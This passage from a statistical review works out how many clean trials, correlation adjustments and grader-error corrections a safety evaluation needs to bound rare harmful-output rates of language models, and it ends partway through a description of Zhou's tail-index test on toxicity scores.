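Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well for evaluations with thousands of examples. But for rare harms, its accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. With one failure in 15,000 trials, the approximation gives an upper limit on the harm rate of 1 in 5,070, while the exact two-sided limit is 1 in 2,690. With ten failures the approximate limit is 12% too low, and with 100 failures it is less than 2% too low. At the one-sided 4-sigma rate, an evaluator would need about 3.2 million trials to expect 100 failures.

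Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation, over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider wider than necessary. That advice is sensible for ordinary benchmark scores but not for a run with no failures. In such a run, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.71/n, so it would reach the two-sided 4-sigma rate after 42,700 trials. A model that failed at exactly that rate would have a 6.7% chance of producing no failures in 42,700 trials, more than the 5% the evaluator meant to allow. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows exactly 5% in this case, so it is no higher than necessary.

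### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

A confidence bound limits how often the method would wrongly pass a model whose harm rate is at or above the threshold, but it does not give the probability that the tested model's rate is below the threshold. To calculate that probability, the evaluator also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the harm rate before the test.

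Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. With no failures, the probability that the rate exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the rule-of-three equation with one extra trial, so the evaluator needs 47,292 clean trials instead of 47,293.

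The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Its 95% bound after a clean run is about 1.92/n, which reduces the requirement to about 30,300 trials for the two-sided 4-sigma rate and 60,600 for the one-sided rate.

The two priors differ this much because the data contain no failures. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to the data, while the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. The extra half a failure would make little difference if there were a hundred real ones, but here the only failures are imaginary. Before any testing, the uniform prior also assigns a 0.0063% probability to the rate being below 1 in 15,787, while the Jeffreys prior assigns 0.51%, 80 times as much.

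Neither prior describes most evaluators' beliefs well. The uniform prior implies a 99% chance that a model fails more than 1% of the time, which is very pessimistic for a model trained to refuse harmful requests. A more realistic prior could further reduce the number of samples required, but Bowyer and colleagues caution that the information needed for such a prior is often unavailable or unreliable. A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose a favourable prior.

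*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bayesian bound doesn't limit the chance of error at each fixed harm rate. For example, a model that failed at exactly the two-sided 4-sigma rate would have a 15% chance of producing no failures in 30,300 trials, which would satisfy the Jeffreys bound. A regulator who wants to limit wrongful passes to 5%, whatever the true rate, should therefore ask for the confidence bound.

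### What existing test suites can establish

Kaur calculated the probability that an unsafe model with harm rate p would pass a suite of size n without a single failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, and calls this the false-certification probability. The table gives Kaur's figures for round harm rates and adds the same calculation for the two 4-sigma rates. The first three columns correspond to the smallest of the eight suites Kaur audited, the widely used AdvBench suite, and the largest of the eight.

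| Harm rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 15,787 (4 sigma, both sides) | 98.4% | 96.8% | 87.5% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 31,574 (4 sigma, harmful side) | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
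| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 trials needed to keep the chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% rate. A clean run puts an upper bound on the harm rate of 1 in 174 for AdvBench and 1 in 701 for the largest suite, which would have to be 23 to 45 times larger to test for the 4-sigma rates.

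Kaur also proposes a stricter criterion based on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a result should change someone's beliefs. It compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate, set by default at half of p. A clean run of n trials multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A clean run reduces those odds by a factor of 10 when this expression equals 1/10, which requires an n of about 2 × ln(10)/p. The first three rows below are Kaur's, and the last two apply the formula to the 4-sigma rates.

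| Elevated harm rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 15,787 | 21,900 | 72,700 | 145,400 |
| 1 in 31,574 | 43,800 | 145,400 | 290,800 |

At the two-sided rate p, it would take 94,600 clean trials to cut the odds of p against the acceptable rate p/2 twentyfold, twice the 47,300 that the 95% bound requires. The test needs more trials because a model with the acceptable rate would also fail occasionally, so a clean run favours that model less strongly than it would favour one that never fails.

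The size of the reduction depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who thinks the two rates equally likely and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should require a hundredfold reduction. At the one-sided 4-sigma rate, that would take 290,800 clean trials, almost three times the 100,000 that Kaur uses as an illustrative feasibility limit.

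For the two-sided 4-sigma rate and the largest existing suite, which has 2,100 trials, the same formula gives a failure much more weight than a clean run. A clean run reduces the odds of the elevated rate by only 6%, while a run with exactly one failure increases them by 87%. A clean run becomes the stronger evidence only above about 10,900 trials. Above about 21,900, exactly one failure favours the lower rate, because more failures would be expected at the elevated rate.

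### Measuring a rate and comparing two models

An evaluator must observe failures to estimate the harm rate rather than just bound it. The relative standard error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), divided by p. For small p, this is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 100 expected failures, or 100/p trials. A relative standard error of 50% requires only four expected failures, or about 63,000 trials for the two-sided rate and 126,000 for the one-sided rate.

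Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. To detect a drop from p₁ to p₂, the standard formula for the number of trials per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.645 limits false claims of improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power). By this formula, detecting a halving from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 trials per model, the same as Kaur's figure. Detecting a halving from the two-sided 4-sigma rate requires about 586,000 trials per model, or about 743,000 if the test has to detect changes in either direction. With 586,000 trials each, the evaluator would expect about 37 failures from the old model and 19 from the new one.

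Kaur's simulations show that existing suites are underpowered for this task even at much higher rates. When the rate halves from 1%, their power to detect the change ranges from 14.9% for the smallest suite to 59.3% for the largest. Several of these suites can bound a 1% rate if a run has no failures, so a suite may be large enough to certify a model but too small to show that the model improved on its predecessor.

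### Several harms and early stopping

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as a claim that the evaluator must test by naming a threshold rate in advance and checking whether the results reject every rate at or above it. They applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

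Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. If an evaluator tests ten harms separately and all ten rates are exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction, one of the two they use, divides the 5% error rate allowed for each test by the number of harms. With ten harms, each needs 83,600 clean trials for the two-sided 4-sigma rate or 167,300 for the one-sided rate. An evaluator can avoid the correction by claiming only that all ten rates are below the threshold, and only if all ten runs are clean. If any harm's rate is above the threshold, the evaluator would make that claim wrongly only if that harm passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

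They also propose saving trials with Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between the threshold rate and some lower rate, and stops when the ratio favours one of the two strongly enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

However, no valid procedure can pass a model on a clean run with fewer trials than the rule of three requires. If a plan passes any model that completes N clean trials, a model at the threshold rate p will pass this way with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping that probability to 5% requires N to be at least 47,293 at the two-sided 4-sigma rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a lower bound for tasks with many steps that reduces to this number for a task with one step and one attempt. In that case, the bound holds for the average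 length of any plan, including plans that adapt or stop at random. The 40% saving must therefore be relative to a larger fixed plan, such as one that allows some failures.

A sequential test can need a longer run of clean trials than the fixed plan. If the test passes the model once the evidence favours the lower rate by 20 to 1, it needs about 52,500 clean trials when the lower rate is a tenth of the threshold and about 94,600 when it is half the threshold.

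An evaluator can save trials by testing in two stages. The fixed plan that allows one failure takes 74,900 trials at the two-sided rate. Under a two-stage plan, the evaluator passes the model after 52,100 trials if none failed. If exactly one failed, they continue to 87,300 trials and pass the model if there is no second failure. A model at the threshold rate passes at the first stage 3.7% of the time and at the second 1.3% of the time, for the permitted total of 5%. A model with a tenth of that rate passes 91% of the time, compared with 92% under the fixed plan, and needs about 58,800 trials on average, roughly a fifth fewer.

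An evaluator who extends the test after seeing a failure does not get this guarantee. Suppose they plan 47,300 trials, see one failure, continue to 74,900 and report the ordinary 95% bound if no other trial fails. A model at the threshold rate then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing another extension after a second failure raises that probability to 9.4%, and allowing one after a third raises it to 10.8%. An evaluator who kept extending the test indefinitely would eventually pass the model.

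*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the remaining risk, meaning the risk of kinds of failure not yet seen. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method resembles a series of bets that the remaining risk is below some value. Each trial without a new kind of failure increases the winnings, and each new kind reduces them. For 95% confidence, the bound excludes a value once the winnings against it reach 20 times the starting stake. If no trial has failed, any failure would be new, so the bound covers the whole harm rate. By the paper's formula, it falls to the two-sided 4-sigma rate after roughly 70,000 clean trials, about one and a half times as many as the fixed plan needs.

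Once failures have occurred, the bound covers only the chance of a kind of failure not seen before. Li and colleagues tested it by resampling about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had grouped into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type. The bound suits a developer who fixes each problem as it appears, but it can't replace a bound on the harm rate if known problems remain. A model that fails once in 100 trials, always in the same known way, has a harm rate of 1% even though it has almost no chance of showing a new kind of failure.

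## Adjusting the count for related prompts and grading errors

A run of 47,300 clean trials is enough to bound the failure rate at the two-sided 4-sigma rate only if the trials are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. Red-team tests rarely meet either condition. If the responses come from families of 25 similar prompts and the grader misses a fifth of harmful outputs, an evaluator may need about 201,000 responses. People also have to check the responses the grader flags, because nearly all flags are false when harmful outputs are this rare.

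### Related prompts and repeated responses

Test suites usually consist of a modest number of templates with varied wording. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. The same is true of several responses to one prompt, or many probes in one expert's campaign. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions, and recommends averaging the scores for each question before calculating a standard error.

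The design effect measures how much this dependence inflates the variance of an estimated rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who proposed it in 1965. For families of m responses each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between families. It is 0 if responses in the same family are no more alike than responses from different families, and 1 if each family passes or fails as a whole. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect.

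With 25 responses per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 47,300 trials become about 161,000 responses, or 322,000 for the one-sided rate. By this formula, a family never counts for more than 1/ρ = 10 independent trials, however many paraphrases it contains. An evaluator therefore gains more from writing new families than from enlarging old ones.

Correlations can be higher than 0.1 in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among 20 responses to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 responses equivalent to about 407 independent responses. On three benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that standard errors allowing for the relationship were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so it ranged from 1.2 to 9.3. None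 of these measurements comes from a safety test, and harmful responses could be more or less correlated.

*Who Gets Named* leaves the design effect out of its comparisons between models because it would correct in the wrong direction. When two models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt is hard for both, and comparing them prompt by prompt removes that variation.

### Why the design effect is only a rough guide

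Kaur calls using an effective sample size in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic. The design effect describes variance, but the bound after a clean run depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family's harm rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread set by ρ.

For a rare harm, the model gives a simple result. Let s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. In a clean run, a family of m responses counts as

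s × [1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(s + m − 1)]

independent trials. With ρ = 0.1, s is 9, and a family of 25 counts as 9 × (1/9 + 1/10 + … + 1/33) = 12.3 trials. The design effect gives only 25/3.4 = 7.4. The table shows the number of clean responses needed for the two-sided 4-sigma rate; the one-sided rate needs twice as many.

| Responses per family | ρ | Design effect | Responses needed, by design effect | Responses needed, by beta-binomial model |
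|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 89,900 | 67,600 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 160,800 | 95,800 |
| 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 279,100 | 147,100 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 1,182,000 | 1,182,000 |

The two methods differ because a family with four failures adds much more to the variance than a family with one, but either means the run is no longer free of failures. The design effect is therefore conservative when used to judge a run with no failures. Under both methods, related prompts make an unsafe model more likely to produce no failures. Kaur also advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. An evaluator should report both the exact bound on the raw counts and a bound from a model of the dependence.

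If every response passes, the run contains no information about ρ, because there is no variance to divide between and within families. The evaluator could estimate ρ from a milder and more common outcome, such as partial compliance, but would have to assume that severe failures cluster in the same way. Without any assumption about clustering, the evaluator has to use ρ = 1 and count families instead of responses.

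#### The Claude 2 model card

The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328 but not the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Kaur accepts the rate per prompt, which has an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

The card reports that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one flagged prompt, which Kaur describes as intraclass correlation put into words. Suppose all four flagged prompts had two harmful responses out of five. The rate per response would be 8/1,640, or 0.49%, ρ would be about 0.25, and the 1,640 responses would count as roughly 830 independent ones. With one harmful response per flagged prompt, the rate would be half that and the responses would be practically independent. The missing count of harmful responses therefore affects both the estimated rate and the effective sample size.

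Such omissions are common. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with the information needed to adjust for dependence. People who rely on news coverage get even less information. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported the four cases and the 328 prompts but left out the five responses per prompt.

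### What grading errors do to a rare rate

A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the two-sided 4-sigma rate, 15,787 outputs contain one real failure on average, and the grader flags about 16 of the harmless ones. At the one-sided rate, it raises about 32 false flags per real failure. An evaluator who counted every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate at least 17 times the true one.

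Missed failures have a smaller effect on the arithmetic, but they make the system look safer than it is. If the grader's sensitivity is 80%, it finds failures at 0.8 times the true rate, so the required number of clean samples rises from 47,300 to 47,300/0.8, or about 59,100. For the one-sided rate, it rises to 118,200.

Together, the two errors make a run with no flags almost impossible. In 59,100 outputs from a perfectly safe model, this grader would raise about 59 false flags, give or take 8. A model that fails at the two-sided 4-sigma rate would get three more. That difference is too small to tell the two models apart by counting flags, so a run can be called clean only after people have read the flagged outputs and found no harm in them.

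### Measured error rates

In recent tests on harmful content, graders fell well short of 99.9% specificity. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human majority labels on the same 596 model outputs. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were general chat models with a short grading instruction. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar split among content moderation models, with one flagging most harmless content and another missing most harmful content.

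Three further studies each checked one grader. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) comes closest to a rare-harm test, because only 2.9% of its 5,000 decisions concerned harmful content. Its grader raised 233 false flags and 70 correct ones. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a grader with human labels on 500 responses, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) did the same on 270.

The table converts their results to the same measures. The last two columns show how each grader would perform at the two-sided 4-sigma rate if people reviewed every flag.

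| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False flags per real failure | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao: trained classifier | 97% | 16% | 2,500 | 48,600 |
| Gao: Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 2,000 | 73,000 |
| Gao: Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 150 | 272,000 |
| Gao: Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 100 | 798,000 |
| *Safety-Flag*: Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 13,400 | 51,400 |
| *Safety-Flag*: OLMo-2-7B | 46% | 10% | 1,600 | 103,000 |
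| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 48% | 4.8% | 760 | 98,600 |
| *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | 2,200 | 48,100 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 13% | 2,100 | 54,600 |

Gao used small chat models as graders and did not tune their instructions, so a stronger grader could do better. But no grader in the table combines high sensitivity with a false-positive rate below 1%, and the example above assumed a rate of 0.1%.

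The adjustment also needs the false-positive rate among harmless responses, which may differ from the published rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports 3.7%, but this is ten errors out of all 270 responses. Only about 76 of those were harmless, so the rate among them is about 13%.

A grader's error rate also varies with the model being tested and the type of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders on outputs from several attack methods and found accuracy close to chance on sets split evenly between harmful and harmless responses. One grader correctly judged 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than harmful advice in regulated fields such as finance.

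Asking the same grader again doesn't help much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models check each answer against a reference ten times. On the main part of the benchmark, repeated verdicts on an item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using several different graders doesn't guarantee correct verdicts either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which its graders nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong.

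### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula recovers the true rate from the share of outputs flagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Flags come from harmful outputs that the grader catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

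flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for the harm rate p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This correction works well for common harms. If Gao's trained classifier, which has a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 84%, flags 40% of outputs, the corrected harm rate is (0.40 − 0.16)/0.814, or about 29%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when a grader is barely better than guessing. For rare harms, the estimate is unstable even with a good grader, because the numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate. These are nearly equal, so a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them. With 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, a harm rate at the two-sided 4-sigma level gives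 a flag rate of 0.00105, compared with a false-positive rate of 0.00100.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the evaluator has unlimited graded outputs and has measured the specificity on 10,000 harmless outputs with human labels. The standard error of the corrected rate is then

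√(0.999 × 0.001/10,000)/0.799 = 0.0004,

which is six times the harm rate itself. Reducing it to half the harm rate would take about 1.56 million human labels. If people simply graded a random sample themselves, they would reach that precision after about 63,000.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than using the same labels for direct human grading. Here, their condition requires the grader to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 33,000 harmless outputs. On one benchmark of chatbot answers, none of the seven graders they tested met the condition even for common outcomes, but a grader did meet it on another benchmark.

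The formula can also return a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of made-up product recommendations, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. Doing this in a safety test would be dangerous, because a run with slightly fewer false flags than expected would be reported as having a harm rate of zero.

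Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both use a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are correct). This ignores failures the grader misses, and precision depends on how common harm is. Gao's trained classifier had a precision of 83.5% on a set in which 45% of outputs were harmful. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision at the two-sided 4-sigma rate would be about 0.04%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula works better here because it allows the harm rate to differ between the labelled set and the test. It still requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, which is doubtful because they vary between models and types of harm.

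### Having people check the outputs

For a rare harm, the practical remedy is to have people review every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Reviewing the flags removes the false positives, so the evaluator no longer has to estimate the specificity. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, this means reading about 59 transcripts from a run of 59,100. With Gao's trained classifier, it means about 7,700 from a run of 48,600.

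The sample of unflagged outputs guards against a grader that misses harm on a large scale. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case with AI agents that carry out transactions. The grader flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct for this, because a flag rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

However, a modest sample of unflagged outputs can't show that misses are rare enough for the 4-sigma level. If people read 1,000 and find no harm, up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, which is 47 times the two-sided 4-sigma rate. People would have to read about 47,300 without finding harm to lower the bound to that rate, which would make the grader pointless.

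The evaluator therefore needs to measure sensitivity separately, on outputs already known to be harmful. Suppose the grader flags 160 of 200 such outputs. The estimate is 80%, but the true figure could be lower. The evaluator can allow for this by splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the sensitivity and the harm rate. The lower bound on sensitivity is then 74%, and the requirement rises from 59,100 clean trials to about 78,900. The known harmful outputs also have to resemble the failures the evaluator is worried about, because a grader's sensitivity to violent content is a poor guide to its sensitivity to dangerous financial advice.

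Human labels can also be wrong. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With a harm this rare, one disputed transcript can decide the result, so the evaluator should settle beforehand how to resolve disagreements.

### A worked example with both corrections

An evaluator collects 100,000 responses from 4,000 prompt families, 25 from each, and assumes ρ = 0.1. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 112 responses, and human reviewers find that none is harmful.

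Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the raw flags gives (0.00112 − 0.001)/0.799 = 0.00015, which would mean 15 harmful responses. With 85 flags, it would give a negative rate. Both counts are within the ordinary variation of a grader that raises 100 false flags on average, so the evaluator should use the reviewers' count of zero.

By the rule of three, zero failures in 100,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of about 1 in 33,400, just low enough to rule out even the one-sided 4-sigma rate. The corrections change this:

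| Calculation | Effective trials, by design effect | 95% upper bound | Effective trials, by beta-binomial model | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100,000 | 1 in 33,400 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,400 |
| Related prompts | 29,400 | 1 in 9,800 | 49,400 | 1 in 16,500 |
| Related prompts and missed harm | 23,500 | 1 in 7,900 | 39,500 | 1 in 13,200 |

After both corrections, the run doesn't rule out either 4-sigma rate. To rule out the two-sided rate, the evaluator would need about 201,000 responses from 8,000 families using the design effect, or about 120,000 from 4,800 families using the beta-binomial model. Ruling out the one-sided rate would take twice as many.

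Multiplying by the sensitivity assumes that the grader catches either all the failures in a family or none of them. If its misses are independent, the grader has several chances to catch a failure in a family that contains several, so the requirement is somewhat lower.

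## Checking whether severity scores have a heavier tail than a normal curve

The sample sizes so far use the normal curve's rates for a 4-sigma event, such as 1 in 31,574 on the harmful side. Such a rate is a good target for a pass-or-fail harm, but for severity scores the rate of a 4-sigma event depends on how the scores are distributed, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of clean, independent trials needed to show with 95% confidence that a harm is rarer than the rate in that row.

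| Distribution of scores | Chance of lying 4 standard deviations above the mean | Factor by which a normal curve understates it | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | none (it overstates it) | – |
| Normal | 1 in 31,574 | 1 | 94,600 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 324 | 97 | 971 |
| Exponential | 1 in 148 | 213 | 444 |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 1 | 1 in 101 | 311 | 303 |
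| Any with a finite variance | at most 1 in 17 | up to 1,857 | 50 |

For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the standard deviation is also 1, so the cutoff is 5 and the chance of exceeding it is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. The Student distribution has a standard deviation of √3, which puts its cutoff at 6.93. The lognormal has a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so its cutoff is 10.29. The logarithm of 10.29 is 2.33, which a standard normal variable exceeds about 1% of the time. The last row gives the 1-in-17 limit from Cantelli's inequality, which also applied to the sigma check.

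Finance has a famous example of this mistake. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described a fund's losses as 25-standard-deviation moves, several days in a row. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that one such day should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years under a normal curve. Under the Student distribution in the table, the chance of a 25-sigma loss is about 1 in 74,000, or one trading day in 295 years, which is about as rare as a 4.2-sigma event under a normal curve. The choice of tail therefore changes the estimate greatly, although the paper said a heavier tail would make no practical difference. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats the "10 sigma" losses of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management as evidence against the normal curve rather than as bad luck.

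### Fitting the tail above a threshold

The sigma check gives no estimate of how heavy a tail is. The standard method for that is called peaks over threshold. It ignores the bulk of the scores and models only the highest ones:

1. Choose a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile of the scores.
2. Subtract u from every score above it. The differences are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by finding the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable.
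4. Read off the tail index ξ, one of the two fitted parameters.

The generalized Pareto distribution gives the probability that an excess is larger than x as

(1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/β) when ξ is 0. The other parameter, β, sets the scale. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain, this one formula is justified for a very wide range of distributions, because their excesses come to follow it as the threshold rises.

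With a positive index, the tail falls off like a power of x and has no upper limit. At ξ = 1/3, doubling a very large excess makes it only 2³ = 8 times rarer. With an index of zero, the tail is exponential, so each step of the same length divides the probability by the same factor. With a negative index, the scores have a maximum of u − β/ξ.

If the tail index is 0.5 or above, the distribution has no finite variance, so the sigma check has no stable standard deviation from which to calculate z-scores. The average excess is finite only if the index is below 1, a condition required for the estimates of average tail losses in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026).

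Small differences in the index ξ greatly change the estimated chance of an extreme score. Suppose 5% of scores exceed the threshold and β is 1. With ξ = 0.2, the chance of a score more than 5 points above the threshold is 0.05 × 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 640. With ξ = 0, it is 0.05 × e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 2,968. With ξ = −0.2, it is zero, because the maximum score is exactly 5 points above the threshold.

The data may not distinguish these cases. The standard error of the estimated index is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. A sample of 1,000 scores has 50 excesses above its 95th percentile, so an estimate of 0 has a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.28, which includes all three cases.

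The choice of threshold also causes trouble, because a low one lets ordinary scores into the fit and a high one leaves too few excesses. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing it and found none that was best for every distribution. They applied many of them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Among the methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the estimated index ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, while the estimated once-a-century rainfall ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. For an evaluator, the fitted chance of a given severe score may often vary less with the choice of threshold than the index does, at least when the score isn't far beyond the data.

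### Why an index near zero does not mean a normal curve

A normal curve has an index of 0 only in the limit of very high thresholds, and a heavier tail does not always have a positive index. The exponential and the lognormal also have a limiting index of 0, although they produce 4-sigma events 213 and 311 times as often as a normal curve, respectively.

At the thresholds people actually use, the picture is different. Belzile and Davison give a formula for the index that describes the tail near a particular threshold. It is the slope of (1 − F)/f, where F is the share of scores below the threshold and f is the density there. Applied to the distributions above, it gives:

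| Distribution | Index in the limit | Near the 95th percentile | Near the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

So normal data should give a somewhat negative index, and an estimate near 0 is a sign of a heavier tail if it is precise enough. This makes a heavier tail easier to detect. An evaluator needs roughly 640 scores, which give 32 excesses (scores above the 95th percentile), to tell the Student distribution from the normal with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. That figure is a minimum, because the standard-error formula is unreliable in small samples. Belzile and Davison suggest never fitting fewer than 20 excesses. The smallest test suite Kaur audited has 250 items, so it would give only 12 or 13.

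The scores also have to vary continuously. *Discrete Extremes* (2017) points out that the generalized Pareto distribution doesn't allow ties, and offers versions for whole-number data. Even those would be of little use on a scale with only seven levels, like Owiredu-Ashley's.

### Zhou's test on toxicity scores

The most careful attempt to use the tail index on language models had a negative result. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether two models could match in average severity and in the average of their worst tenth of scores but have different tail indices. If so, the index would reveal a risk that those two averages don't show.

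Zhou gave the same 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings, to four open-weight models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one completion per prompt, and the classifier Detoxify scored its toxicity as a probability from 0 to 1. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five gates that any comparison had to pass:

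1. The two models' mean scores are practically equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenths are practically equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 excesses.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
5. Each model's index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

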